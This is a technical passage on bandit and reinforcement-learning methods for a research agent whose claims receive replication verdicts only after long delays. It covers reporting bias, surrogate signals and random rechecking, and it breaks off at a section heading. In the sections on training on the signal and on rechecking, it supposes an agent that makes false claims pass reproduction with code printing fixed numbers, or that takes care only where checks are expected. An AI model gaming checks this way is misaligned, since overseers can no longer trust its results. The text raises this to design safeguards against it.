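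Filing speed also affects how soon a decision can take effect. Alban, Chick and Forster (2023), in *Value-based clinical trials*, model a trial whose results arrive after a fixed delay and weigh its cost against the benefit to all later patients. A short trial that recruits quickly can enrol as many participants as a long one that recruits slowly. Fast recruitment may cost more, but slow recruitment leaves more patients on the old treatment. They conclude that planners should choose the recruitment rate and duration together, rather than the sample size alone.

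### When replicators can follow only some claims

An operator might be able to fund only a fraction of the 1,800 replications that the agent would have under way at once. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays*, study a learner that can track at most C outstanding results at a time and never sees the others. If rewards can change arbitrarily and the delay is fixed, the best possible regret is on the order of

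√(TK(1 + *d*/C) + T*d* ln K).

The first part comes from getting few verdicts, and the second from getting them late. Once C reaches about K/ln K, the first part is no longer larger than the second, and tracking more results improves the rate by at most a constant factor. For five strategies, K/ln K is only about three.

| Replications under way at once (C) | Regret, without constants |
|---|---|
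| 1 | 11,950 |
| 3 | 8,420 |
| 10 | 6,750 |
| 100 | 5,990 |
| 1,800 | 5,910 |

The learner chooses at random which results to track and gives them extra weight to make up for the rest. If it tracks one claim in 180, for example, it counts each verdict 180 times.

The same researchers extend this to continuous settings in *Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026). If the learner sees only the reward for its own choice, as it does with a verdict, limited tracking multiplies the learning term in their bound by (1 + outstanding/C)^(1/4). Tracking 180 of 1,800 outstanding claims makes that term 1.8 times as large.

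A small number of verdicts is enough in the worst case only because old verdicts are worth so little there. If success rates are fixed, an agent that tracks ten claims at a time would learn far too slowly. It would receive about 60 verdicts in five years, or 12 per strategy, so the sampling error in the difference between two strategies would be about 20 percentage points, as large as the true difference. An operator who expects stable success rates should therefore pay for many more replications than the worst-case theory requires.

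## What if failures are reported at a different speed from successes, or one of them is never reported?

If successes and failures are reported at different speeds, an agent that ranks strategies by the verdicts received so far can put them in the wrong order, and filing more claims does not correct the ranking. The agent can guard against this by calculating how much the missing verdicts could change each strategy's success rate, but it then needs nearly all of the verdicts instead of a fair sample. If too many failures are never reported, no algorithm can reliably find the best strategy.

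### How the worse strategy can look better

Suppose 60% of strategy A's claims replicate and 40% of strategy B's do. So far, 40% of A's successes and 90% of its failures have been reported, compared with 90% of B's successes and 40% of its failures. The table shows the result for 100 claims from each strategy.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 60 | 40 |
| Successes reported | 24 | 36 |
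| Failures reported | 36 | 24 |
| Verdicts pending | 40 | 40 |
| Observed success rate | 40% | 60% |
| Success rate if all pending claims fail | 24% | 36% |
| Success rate if all pending claims succeed | 64% | 76% |

Each strategy's observed rate is the other's true rate. With 10,000 claims from each strategy, the percentages would be the same, and the confidence intervals would be narrow enough for ordinary successive elimination to drop A permanently. The last two rows show that, whatever the pending verdicts are, A's rate lies between 24% and 64% and B's between 36% and 76%. These ranges overlap, so the agent cannot yet eliminate either strategy.

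A bias that affects all strategies equally does less harm. If a share *s* of successes and a share *f* of failures have reported, a strategy with success rate *p* has an observed rate of

*s p* / (*s p* + *f* (1 − *p*)).

This rises with *p*, so the ranking stays correct as long as *s* and *f* are the same for every strategy.

Even when all strategies have the same lags, *s* and *f* can differ between strategies because some claims are older than others. Suppose successes are reported after six months and failures after twelve, and the agent switches from A to B at month 12. At month 24 it has every verdict on A and sees A's true success rate of 60%. It has only successes from B, because none of B's failures has been reported yet, so it sees a success rate of 100%. Rotating evenly between strategies prevents this error by keeping their claims the same age.

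### Do negative results take longer to appear?

In clinical trials, failures are published more slowly than successes and are less likely to be published. *How long do clinical trials take to publish their results?*, a 2024 Cochrane review, combined 204 reports that tracked 165,135 trials and found that only 53% of the trials had been published in full. Trials with positive results took 2 years to publish on average, compared with 2.6 years for those with negative or null results, and had 2.69 times the odds of publication.

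Suppose that half of all trials are positive and that 53% of all trials are published. Publication rates of about 65% for positive trials and 41% for the rest would match the review's figures, and 61% of published trials would then be positive, rather than 50%. If these rates applied to verdicts, strategies with true success rates of 60% and 40% would appear to have rates of about 70% and 51%, which are both too high but still in the right order.

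Other studies have mostly found the same pattern. *Positive Outcomes Influence the Rate and Time to Publication* reports that negative trial results were published less often and later than positive ones, but in journals with similar impact factors, which suggests that editors were not the main cause. *Time to publication among completed diagnostic accuracy studies* reports that studies with lower accuracy estimates took longer to be published. An earlier study by the same researchers looked for trends over time in 48 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. In 8 of the 12 significant trends it found, estimated accuracy fell as later studies appeared.

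The evidence is weaker in social research. *Publication bias, time-lag bias, and place-of-publication bias in social intervention research* covers Swedish studies. Among the 339 that gave a start date, those with significant findings took 60.8 months from start to publication, and the others took 69.6. The researchers did not count this difference as statistically significant, although its p-value of 0.021 would pass the usual 5% threshold. They looked only at published articles, so their figures leave out unpublished studies.

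These figures all concern original studies, and there is much less evidence about replications. *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)* suggests that journals may be less willing to publish replications that contradict earlier findings, but this is an opinion, not a measurement. In the survey *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research*, a quarter of respondents who had tried to replicate other people's work had no plans to publish the attempt. The published figure does not separate successful attempts from failed ones.

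An operator could avoid most publication bias by paying replicators for every verdict and collecting the verdicts directly. Failures could still take longer to report than successes, because a replicator who finds no effect may repeat the experiment before reporting, or the plan may require more data only when the first batch shows no effect.

### Eliminating a strategy only when pending verdicts cannot save it

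Lancewicki and colleagues turned the limits in the table into an algorithm, Optimistic-Pessimistic Successive Elimination (OPSE):

1. The agent rotates through the strategies still in contention.
2. For each strategy it calculates a pessimistic rate, which counts every pending claim as a failure, and an optimistic rate, which counts every pending claim as a success.
3. It widens the range between them by a margin for chance, √(2 ln T / m) on each side, where m is the number of claims filed with that strategy.
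4. It drops a strategy when the top of its range lies below the bottom of another's.

Let *d*(q) again be the number of rounds within which a fraction q of verdicts arrive. Apart from constants, the regret of OPSE is at most

sum over inferior strategies of ln T / Δ(*a*) + ln K × (longest *d*(1 − Δ(*a*)/4) of any inferior strategy + the best strategy's *d*(1 − Δmin/4)),

where Δmin is the smallest gap.

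The quantile is so high because each range is as wide as the share of claims still pending. If that share is below half the gap for both strategies, their ranges cannot overlap. The proof uses a quarter of the gap instead, to leave room for sampling error, so for a gap of 0.2 the agent must wait for 95% of the verdicts.

When lags depend on outcomes, the agent can no longer ignore a few very slow replications. If 10% of verdicts take five years, the 95% quantile of the lag is five years, which is the whole length of the project, so the bound provides no guarantee.

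OPSE also does badly in the original running example, where every verdict takes exactly nine months. The agent always has 360 claims per strategy awaiting a verdict, and OPSE treats them as unknown. Even with no margin for chance, it could not distinguish a 60% rate from a 40% rate until the pending share fell below one sixth, after 10,800 claims. With the narrower margin of √(2/m), it would need about 14,600 claims, more than the agent files in five years, whereas ordinary successive elimination needed 2,800.

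Some of this caution is unavoidable. Lancewicki and colleagues prove that for some pair of strategies the regret is at least half the gap Δ times *d*(1 − 2Δ). An example with a gap of 0.2 illustrates the proof. Out of every 100 claims from either strategy, 30 successes and 30 failures are reported immediately. Of the remaining 40, 30 replicate under the better strategy and 10 under the worse one. The two strategies produce identical data until these late verdicts arrive. If the verdicts take nine months, the agent loses at least 180 successes.

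In a simulation with three strategies, Lancewicki and colleagues delayed the best strategy's successes and the other strategies' failures by 5,000 rounds. OPSE had less regret than UCB, which chose the inferior strategies more often at first and never made up the loss. Standard successive elimination dropped the best strategy, and its regret then grew with every claim.

Outcome-dependent lags are even harder to handle when strategies share features. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that the delay term in a linear bandit then grows with the square root of the number of features, so it is about 3.2 times as large with ten features as with one. No algorithm can avoid this factor, which is absent when lags are unrelated to outcomes.

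### Finding the best strategy without its verdicts

OPSE needs the best strategy's verdicts, because it can drop an inferior strategy only after the best one has a high pessimistic rate. In the opening example, suppose all of B's verdicts arrive but A's remaining ones never do. B's rate is then known to be 40%, but A's pessimistic rate stays at 24%, so OPSE would keep rotating between them forever.

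The optimistic rates are enough to choose correctly here. A's is 64% and B's has fallen to 40%, so A must be better if the missing verdicts don't include too many failures. In any case, A's optimistic rate can never fall below its true rate of 60%, apart from sampling error. Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, uses this fact to remove the need for verdicts on the best strategy. Counting every pending claim as a success is called optimistic completion, and Han's algorithm, Balanced Historical Optimism (BHO), works as follows:

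1. The agent calculates each strategy's optimistic rate and adds a margin for chance.
2. It keeps the lowest value that this sum has ever had for the strategy, called the historical index. A new claim counts as a success while it is pending, so without this step the agent could make a strategy look better just by using it more.
3. The strategy with the highest index is the leader. Any other strategy is eligible if its index plus its margin is at least as high as the leader's index.
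4. The agent files its next claim with whichever eligible strategy has the fewest claims so far.
5. It adds the verdicts that have arrived and updates the indices.

BHO never drops a strategy permanently. The leader's index may be high only because many of its claims are pending, and if those claims fail, a strategy that is now ineligible can become eligible again.

Han's bound has an adjustable number c, at least 0 and less than 1. Apart from constants and logarithms, regret is at most

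sum over inferior strategies of 1 / ((1 − c)² Δ(*a*)) + D / (1 − c),

where D is the longest *d*(1 − cΔ(*a*)) of any inferior strategy. The best strategy's verdicts can take any length of time or never arrive. The agent does not need to know c, so the most favourable value applies. With c = 1/4 the quantile is the same as in OPSE's bound. A larger c lets the agent do without more of the verdicts but increases both terms.

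Suppose that 83% of verdicts on an inferior strategy arrive, as in SCORE, and that its gap is 0.2. The bound then requires c to be at least 0.85, which multiplies the learning term by 44. Han also proves a sharper version in which only missing failures count, because optimistic completion already scores missing successes correctly. If 60% of the missing verdicts are failures, missing failures are 10.2% of all claims, so c can be 0.51 and the factor falls to about 4. If only 66% of verdicts arrived, as in the cancer biology project, the same 60% share would put missing failures at just over 20% of claims, slightly more than the gap, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

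The constants in the bound are in the thousands, so the bound gives no useful number for 12,000 claims. Han derives a more informative formula for the simplest case, with immediate and deterministic rewards. In the running example, it implies about 1,560 claims with each inferior strategy, or about 1,250 lost successes before any delay. Han also proposes a variant that balances claims only when the leader has many pending. It keeps the same guarantee and needs a quarter as many claims with inferior strategies in that simple case, but Han's experiments did not include it.

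Those experiments covered 59 patterns of reporting. BHO lost less than OPSE in 56 of them and tied in the other three. In 32 patterns, either only the best strategy's failures were reported or none of its results were, and OPSE did no better there than spreading claims evenly. But BHO's balancing was often unnecessary, since a simpler rule, always using the strategy with the highest historical index, beat it in 40 of the 59 patterns.

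Han also tested the algorithms on four classifiers of handwritten digits, with simulated reporting. In one test, every error was reported but only 5% of the best classifier's correct answers were. Its observed accuracy was 66.1%, lower than that of the two worst classifiers, although the reporting rates imply a true accuracy of about 97.5%. After 65,536 rounds, BHO had lost 19% as much as an even spread would, and a UCB rule based on observed averages had lost 31–32%. The UCB rule did better where the reporting did not bias the averages, losing 6–15% as much as an even spread after 16,384 rounds, while BHO lost 39–41%. An operator should therefore have some reason to suspect biased reporting before choosing BHO.

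### When no algorithm can succeed

Han's guarantee stops at c = 1, where the share of verdicts missing from an inferior strategy can equal its gap. Han proves this limit with an example in which every strategy produces the same data. For example, each of five strategies could have 50% of its claims succeed at once, 37.5% fail at once and 12.5% never get a verdict. If the missing verdicts are all successes for one strategy and all failures for the other four, the first has a true success rate of 62.5% and the others have a rate of 50%.

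The agent could file claims forever without learning which strategy is best. Whatever algorithm it uses, there is some choice of best strategy for which it gets at least 1,200 fewer successes over 12,000 claims than it would by always using that strategy. Choosing at random loses just as many. Only information about the missing verdicts could help.

A second version of the proof works even if every verdict eventually arrives. It uses two strategies with a gap of 0.125. Slightly more than 87.5% of the inferior strategy's verdicts arrive immediately, and the rest arrive just after the project ends. In one of two possible cases, any algorithm still loses at least one success per 32 claims, or 375 over the running example.

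### When silence may mean failure

In some systems, unlike those discussed so far, only successes are reported. Online advertisers, for example, get a signal when a customer buys something but none when a customer decides not to. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) cites data from the advertising company Criteo in which only 35% of purchases came within an hour of the advertisement and about 13% came more than two weeks after it. A replication gate would work the same way if replicators announced successes and abandoned everything else without reporting it.

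If failures are never reported, the average of the verdicts received is useless because it is always 100%. Vernade and colleagues assume that the agent knows how long successes take to be reported. The agent estimates the success rate by dividing the number of reported successes by the number of claims, with each claim weighted by the probability that a success would have been reported by now. Suppose a strategy has 50 older claims, for which this probability is 80%, and 50 newer ones, for which it is 20%. These count as 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 50 claims, so 25 reported successes imply a success rate of 50%.

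If successes are reported only within a fixed window, the problem is as hard as an ordinary bandit with all success rates multiplied by the share of successes reported in time. If half of them are, success rates of 60% and 40% become 30% and 20%, and the long-run lower bound requires about 3.2 times as many claims with each inferior strategy. Losing half of the verdicts at random would only double the number, because the agent would know which ones were missing.

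This correction assumes that all strategies share one known distribution of lags. In *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*, Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues (2020) let the distributions differ, but show that some knowledge of them is still necessary because a strategy that always succeeds, but whose successes are never reported, produces the same data as one that always fails. Their algorithm, PatientBandits, needs a limit on how many verdicts can be very late, and it widens each strategy's margin to allow for the late ones. The limit rules out a lag of exactly nine months for every claim, so their guarantee does not cover the running example. An operator could avoid the difficulty by requiring replicators to report failures and abandoned attempts separately.

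### Scoring every claim at a fixed deadline

A simple remedy is to score each claim when it reaches a fixed age, and to ignore younger claims even if their verdicts have arrived. If successes take six months and failures twelve, a strategy with a true rate of 60% and a steady flow of claims would produce these averages:

| Month | All verdicts so far | Claims at least 12 months old |
|---|---|---|
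| 9 | 100% | no claims yet |
| 18 | 75% | 60% |
| 24 | 69% | 60% |
| 60 | 63% | 60% |

Setting a deadline by which every verdict arrives removes the bias and makes OPSE's ranges unnecessary. With a nine-month deadline in the running example, the agent would use ordinary successive elimination.

The drawback is a longer blind period. In the running example, a twelve-month deadline means 384 lost successes, compared with 288 for nine months. In simulations with a deadline of 1,000 rounds, Vernade and colleagues found that policies that ignored the newest claims did much worse early on than those that corrected for lag, though both do equally well in the long run.

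Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues (2018), in *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, analyse a deadline for systems in which only successes are reported. Their agent counts a claim as a failure if no success is reported within m rounds, and ignores any later report. This multiplies each strategy's estimated success rate by the share of its successes that meet the deadline, which preserves the ranking if that share is the same for all strategies. They prove that the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least on the order of √(KT / share). A longer deadline raises the share but increases the delay term in their bound. They suggest a deadline of twice the mean delay as a rule of thumb, by which time at least half of the successes must have arrived. A mean delay of nine months gives an 18-month deadline and a blind loss of 576.

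A deadline doesn't correct for verdicts that are still missing when it passes. Suppose the figures in the opening example are those at the deadline. Counting pending claims as failures gives success rates of 24% for A and 36% for B. Discarding them gives 40% and 60%, and counting them as successes gives 64% and 76%. All three rules rank B first, although it is the worse strategy.

Keeping the full range for each strategy is safe, but the agent may never be able to eliminate the worse strategy on this evidence alone. If 17% of verdicts were still missing, as with SCORE's unfinished replications, the ranges for strategies with true rates of 60% and 40% would overlap slightly, even if the missing verdicts were a fair sample.

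It would be better to spend the money on following up a random sample of the pending claims. Suppose the agent has filed 1,000 claims with each strategy, and 400 from each are still pending at the deadline. The operator picks 50 of each at random and pays to finish them all. About 45 of A's and 5 of B's would succeed. A's estimated rate becomes 24% + 40% × 0.9 = 60%, and B's becomes 36% + 40% × 0.1 = 40%. The sampling adds an error of only about 1.7 percentage points to each estimate.

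The follow-up can work even if some of the sampled replications can't be completed. If 10 of the 50 remain unfinished for each strategy, the unknown share falls from 40% of claims to about 8%. Leaving aside sampling error, A's rate must then be at least 52% and B's at most 48%.

The deadline only has to limit which results the agent learns from. An operator can still pay for a success that arrives late, and refusing to pay would encourage the agent to choose claims that are quick to check.

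## When can early signals stand in for the verdict?

An early signal, such as whether an automated reproduction passes, can stand in for the verdict only if it captures everything about a strategy that affects replication and its relation to the verdict stays the same. Rewarding an agent for the signal tends to violate both conditions, so the safer methods treat the signal as a provisional estimate and keep collecting some verdicts.

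### From strategy to signal to verdict

An intermediate observation is something the agent sees soon after it files a claim, well before the verdict. Automated reproduction is an obvious candidate because it is fast. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, give an example from academic publishing, where preliminary reviews hint at whether a journal will accept a paper. Translated into claims and verdicts, their model has three steps:

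1. The agent chooses a strategy and files a claim.
2. The claim immediately shows one of S possible signals, which Esposito and colleagues call states. With two pass-or-fail checks, say a reproduction and a robustness test, there are four.
3. The verdict arrives *d* rounds later. Its chance of being a success depends on the signal and not on the strategy that produced the claim.

The model has two links, from strategy to signal and from signal to verdict, and each can be stable or change arbitrarily. Esposito and colleagues prove that only the second link determines how fast regret grows. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and its last column is for four signals.

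| Link from signal to verdict | Growth of regret | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | √((K + min(S, *d*))T) | about 330 |
| Arbitrary change | √((K + *d*)T) | about 4,650 |

If the second link is stable, every verdict on a claim with a given signal helps the agent learn what that signal is worth, however old the verdict is and whichever strategy produced the claim. Changes in the first link do little harm because the agent sees the signals immediately.

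If the second link can change arbitrarily, the worst case is the same as with no signals. The proof uses two signals, where one strategy always leads to the first and all the others always lead to the second. The agent therefore learns from the signal only whether it used that one strategy, which it already knew.

### How MetaBIO replaces missing verdicts

MetaBIO, the algorithm that Esposito and colleagues propose, is a layer on top of any bandit algorithm that can handle delay, such as a version of Exp3. For a constant delay it works as follows:

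1. The underlying algorithm picks a strategy. The agent files a claim and sees its signal.
2. The agent adds any verdicts that have just arrived to a separate record for each signal.
3. If the new claim's signal already has at least *d* verdicts on record, the agent immediately gives the underlying algorithm the average of those verdicts, with a small optimistic adjustment, as though it were the verdict on the new claim.
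4. If the signal has fewer than *d* verdicts, the agent waits until the claim's own verdict arrives and then passes on the signal's updated average.

The agent has to wait for at most about 2S*d* claims, however long the project lasts. In the running example, that limit is 2 × 4 × 1,800 = 14,400 claims, more than the 12,000 the agent files in five years. If the four signals were equally common, each would reach 1,800 verdicts only in month 45. With a threshold of 100 verdicts, the agent could stop waiting in month 11, with a typical error of about 5 percentage points in each average, but the theorem does not cover a threshold that low.

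The table also leaves out a start-up loss. Until verdicts arrive, the agent doesn't know which signals predict good ones, and Esposito and colleagues prove that any algorithm can lose on the order of (*d* + 1)√S as a result. That is about 3,600 in the running example, so signals reduce the five-year total only from about 4,650 to about 3,900. The start-up loss does not grow with time, so signals help more in a longer project. Over ten years the totals would be about 6,600 without signals and 4,100 with them. An agent that already knew from earlier projects what each signal was worth would avoid the start-up loss and could learn as if there were no delay.

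In simulations with four actions, three signals and delays of 50 to 200 rounds, MetaBIO did much better than the same underlying algorithm without signals. The advantage shrank as the number of signals grew from 4 to 12. With 14 signals and a delay of four rounds, MetaBIO did worse than the algorithm without signals. A variant called MetaAdaBIO avoids this by starting without signals and switching to MetaBIO only when the accumulated delay is large enough to justify it.

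A research agent's delay is so long that it will rarely have too many signals in this sense, unless it treats every written review as a separate signal. But the start-up loss also grows with the number of signals, which is a reason to group them into broad categories.

### Strategies that change while signals keep their meaning

Signals are most useful when strategies change often. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, study strategies whose signals change abruptly from time to time, while each signal's success rate stays fixed. Their algorithm uses only recent rounds to estimate how often each strategy leads to each signal. It uses all the verdicts so far to estimate each signal's success rate, because old verdicts are still valid.

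An algorithm that ignores signals can lose on the order of *d* successes after every change. With signals, the delay term in Vernade and colleagues' bound is S × (*d* + 1) for the whole project, where S is the number of signals. The bound therefore favours using signals when there are more changes than signals. It would not favour them with four signals and a change every five years.

Vernade and colleagues tested the algorithm over 8,000 rounds with four actions, three signals and three changes. At delays of 100, 500 and 1,000 rounds, it did better than standard algorithms that ignored the signals. The losses of those algorithms kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. At long delays, the same was true of an algorithm that ignored the signals but knew exactly when each change happened.

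### When the signal leaves something out

Statisticians call an early outcome that stands in for a later one a surrogate. Doctors may use a change in cholesterol, for example, as a surrogate for heart disease. The models above require that claims with the same signal have the same chance of replication for every strategy. This is a strict condition, and reproduction is unlikely to meet it because chance findings can pass a reproduction check too.

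Suppose strategy A confirms its findings on held-out data and strategy B does not. Both produce tidy code, so 90% of their claims pass an automated reproduction.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Both, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that pass | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Passing claims that replicate | 64% | 42% | 53% |
| Failing claims that replicate | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| All claims that replicate | 60% | 40% | 50% |

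An agent that values every passing claim at 53% and every failing claim at 23% will estimate a success rate of 50% for both strategies. More claims will not help it tell the strategies apart. If it divides claims equally between them, it loses one success for every ten claims, or 1,200 over five years, compared with the 288 lost to the lag when success rates are fixed.

The check looks useful for individual claims, since claims that pass replicate more than twice as often as those that fail. But a signal can predict individual outcomes well and still rank the strategies backwards. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) gives an artificial example in which the signal's correlation with the true outcome was +0.77 across individual cases but −1.0 across the options' averages. Choosing the option with the best signal gave a result 50% worse than choosing at random.

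They produced the same reversal with public data on forest types. The signal was a classifier's confidence, and they trained the classifier to give more and more weight to rare types, a common correction for unbalanced data. At first, following the signal gave 50% higher accuracy than the best fixed choice. At an intermediate weighting, accuracy was 27% lower than the best fixed choice, even though the correlation across individual cases was still positive, at +0.32. At the strongest weighting, accuracy was 83% lower.

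Lee and colleagues also found a possible case in a working system that chose among five push notifications for an online marketplace. Across the five messages, the same-day response that the system learned from had a correlation of about −0.8 with eventual purchases. This is weak evidence, because five items ranked at random would show a correlation at least that negative about once in 15 tries. Lee and colleagues advise comparing signals and outcomes option by option, but an agent with only five strategies would get similarly weak evidence from that comparison.

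Vernade and colleagues tested what happens when some rounds violate the condition. In those rounds, the signal was meaningless and the reward depended directly on the action. One test had two actions, no delay and no changes over time. When 10% of rounds violated the condition, their algorithm did at least as well as ordinary UCB. At 30%, it still learned if the direct effect favoured the action with the better signals. If the direct effect favoured the other action, that action was better overall, by about 56% to 52%, but the algorithm failed to learn this. In a harder version with delays and changes, no algorithm they tested could solve the problem once half of the rounds violated the condition.

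More detailed signals make the condition easier to meet. For example, a record of whether the agent used held-out data would separate A from B in the table. But more detail means more signals, and the agent needs verdicts on each one.

### When the agent is trained on the signal

A signal that meets the condition may stop meeting it once the agent is rewarded for it. Suppose that for both strategies, 80% of passing claims and 20% of failing claims replicate. Two thirds of A's claims pass and one third of B's do, which gives the true success rates of 60% and 40%. The signal is now a perfect surrogate, and the agent correctly prefers A.

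Then the agent finds a way to make all of B's claims pass without making any of them more likely to be true. It might write code that prints the reported numbers regardless of the data. B's success rate is still 40%, but the agent now estimates it at 80% and switches to B. It loses 360 successes in the nine months before the first verdict on these claims arrives.

The verdicts do not correct the mistake if the agent uses them only to update the value of each signal, as MetaBIO does. As the value of a pass gradually falls from 80% towards 40%, the estimate for A also falls, to (2/3 × 40%) + (1/3 × 20%) = 33%, so B still has the higher estimate. The agent keeps losing one success for every five claims. It could avoid this by keeping a separate record of each signal for each strategy, but then it would again have to wait for verdicts on every strategy, which the signal was supposed to make unnecessary.

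In Esposito and colleagues' terms, training on the signal has made the link from signal to verdict unstable. This moves the problem towards the second row of their table, where signals do not help in the worst case. The problem may be even harder than in that row, because their guarantees assume that changes are fixed in advance and do not depend on what the agent does.

### Combining early signals with late outcomes

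An agent can also use early signals without assuming that they are perfect. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, developed a method for recommending new podcasts on Spotify. The reward was the number of days on which a listener returned to a show in the 59 days after first hearing it, so the full result took about two months. The method has three parts:

1. From older shows with complete records, the system learns how listening usually develops and how strongly each day's listening predicts the later days.
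2. For a new show, it starts from this pattern and updates its estimate every day, using both complete and partial records. The estimate comes with a measure of uncertainty, which stays large if the early data are not very informative.
3. It chooses shows by Thompson sampling.

The researchers learned the pattern from 200 shows and tested the method on 200 others. The first eight days of listening explained half of the variation in the shows' average rewards, and the first month explained 95%. In 180-day simulations, a system that learned only from whether listeners came back the next day did about as well as the full method for a month, but then stopped improving. A system that waited for complete results did badly for the first 60 days. Of the three, the full method came closest to matching a system that saw every result immediately.

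Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in an extended paper also called *Impatient Bandits*, prove a regret bound equal to the bound without early data multiplied by exp(−V), where V measures how much the early data reveal about the true average reward. If the agent has plenty of early signals on every strategy but no verdicts yet, and the strategies' average signals and success rates are normally distributed with correlation *r*, the multiplier is √(1 − *r*²). A correlation of 0.5 reduces the bound by only 13%, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it by 40%, so signals have to be very good before they remove most of the regret caused by waiting.

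Spotify also tested the approach on hundreds of millions of users over two months. The control group's system learned only from complete 60-day results. For recently released shows, the new system led to nearly 30% more first listens per recommendation shown and over 50% more listening days over the following 60 days. Across all shows, listening days rose by 7%, while first listens fell slightly. The new system ranked shows by its best estimates and did not deliberately explore, so the test supports the prediction method more than the full bandit algorithm.

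A research agent would find this harder to copy. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the learned pattern with an uninformative starting point, the method did about as badly as waiting for complete results. Spotify had 200 earlier shows to learn from, each with at least 2,400 listener records, whereas the whole SCORE programme tested 274 claims. Each day of early listening also counts towards the final reward, but a reproduction is a separate test from the replication. Interim results from a replication already under way, such as those from the first half of its participants, would be more like early listening.

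### Rechecking the signal on a random sample

An operator who relies mainly on signals can still send a random sample of claims for replication. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, show how to use such a sample so that a bad signal cannot bias the agent's estimates. The agent first predicts the verdict from the signal. If the operator does not check the claim, the agent uses the prediction. If the operator does check it, the agent uses

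prediction + (verdict − prediction) / (probability of checking).

Suppose the agent predicts 80% for passing claims, the true rate has fallen to 40%, and the operator checks 10% of them. An unchecked claim counts as 0.8, a checked success as 2.8 and a checked failure as −7.2. The average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 2.8 − 0.06 × 7.2 = 0.40, which is the true rate. The estimate is correct on average even when the prediction is poor, though a good prediction makes it less noisy. This would have protected the agent in the example where it learned to make B's claims pass, because the correction applies to each strategy's own claims.

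Checking fewer claims adds noise. If the operator obtains B verdicts for T claims, Lee and Kosorok's bound is proportional to 1 + √(T/B). Checking 10% of claims instead of all of them raises this factor from 2 to about 4.2. They prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on √(T/B) in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. Their model has no delay, whereas in the running example each correction would arrive nine months after the claim.

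The operator can use the same sample to detect when a signal has stopped predicting replication. Suppose 200 claims a month pass and the operator checks 20 of them. If the replication rate of passing claims falls from 80% to 40%, one month's verdicts would almost certainly show the drop, but they would arrive about ten months after it. A fall to 75% would be much harder to detect. Even after 256 checks, which would take about 13 months, the operator would have only an even chance of seeing a drop of at least two standard errors.

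Checking whether the signal ranks strategies correctly takes even longer. Twenty checks a month, split among five strategies, give four verdicts a month on each. It would take a year of checks for a gap of 0.2 between two strategies to reach two standard errors, and the last of those verdicts would arrive nine months after that.

The operator can get more from the same budget of checks by using the claims' signals to choose which ones to check. Lee and Kosorok's algorithm checks a claim more often when its verdict would help decide between competing policies and its signal leaves that verdict uncertain. In a simulation with 100,000 rounds and 3,000 checks, the algorithm lost much less reward than checking at random or using all the checks at the start. On data from a video app, choosing checks by the signal helped most when the budget covered 4% to 8% of rounds.

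The operator must sometimes check every kind of claim that matters to the choice. If the operator stopped checking claims that pass reproduction because they seemed safe, the agent could learn to get false claims through reproduction undetected. The checks must also be unpredictable, or the agent could take care only over the claims it expects the operator to check.

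## What does delay add when a claim is the result of many decisions?

When a claim results from many decisions, a replication lag adds a one-off loss if conditions are stable and a growing one if they change, much as it does for a bandit. Even if replication were instant, the agent would still have to work out which of its decisions deserve the credit or the blame, because a verdict applies to the whole claim. If each decision matters only a little, this can take far more verdicts than a research agent would receive in five years.

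### Two problems called delayed reward

Suppose the agent spends three hours on a claim, choosing a question, then a design, an analysis and a way to write up the result. Nobody can replicate the claim until it is finished, so the agent gets no reward for its choice of question during those three hours, and the later reward also depends on everything it did after that choice. Reinforcement learning researchers call this delayed reward, and they call the task of dividing the reward among the steps credit assignment.

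The replication lag also delays the reward, but it begins when the claim is finished. The verdict arrives nine months later, after the agent has filed 1,800 other claims. The length of this lag and the number of steps in a claim can vary independently, so adding steps makes credit assignment harder even when the lag stays the same.

### From strategies to episodes

The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process. In research, an episode is the work on one claim. At each of H steps, the agent observes its situation (formally, a state), picks one of A options and moves to a new situation that depends partly on chance. A policy is a rule that assigns an option to every situation.

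Suppose there are four steps, three possible situations at each step and A = 5 options in every situation. That makes S = 12 situations in total and 5^12, or about 244 million, possible policies. A bandit algorithm that treated every policy as a separate strategy could never try them all. Reinforcement learning uses what policies have in common, so it needs to learn about only S × A = 60 combinations of situation and option.

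### The cost of the lag under stable conditions

*Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi, 2021) studies random delays in this model for a broad family of algorithms that, like UCB, favour options whose value is uncertain. As with bandits, the delay adds a term to regret that is proportional to the mean delay and does not grow with the number of episodes.

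In their main theorems, the agent learns nothing about an episode until its feedback arrives. A research agent knows at once what it did and what it observed, and only the verdict is late. For late rewards alone, Howson and colleagues expect the added regret to be on the order of

S × A × mean delay,

and they prove this for one well-known algorithm. With a single situation, the expression becomes the number of options times the delay, which is the form of the delay term for UCB. In the four-step example it comes to 60 × 1,800 = 108,000. Each step can earn up to 1 in their model, so a claim can earn up to 4, and dividing by 4 gives 27,000 successes. The agent files only 12,000 claims, so the bound shows how the loss grows but not how large it would be.

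They compare two ways of using late feedback. With active updating, the agent revises its policy whenever feedback arrives. With lazy updating, it waits until the number of observations of some combination has grown by a set fraction, such as doubling. The bound for lazy updating favours long waits when delays are large, but shorter waits did better in their experiments.

The experiments used a chain of up to 30 positions in which only the last gives a reward. The agent must choose "right" at every step to get there, and an inefficient explorer would need at least 2^30 episodes, about a billion, to learn this. Active updating did best, and lazy updating came close when the waits were short. The added regret grew in proportion to the mean delay, as the theory predicts.

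### The cost when the criteria change

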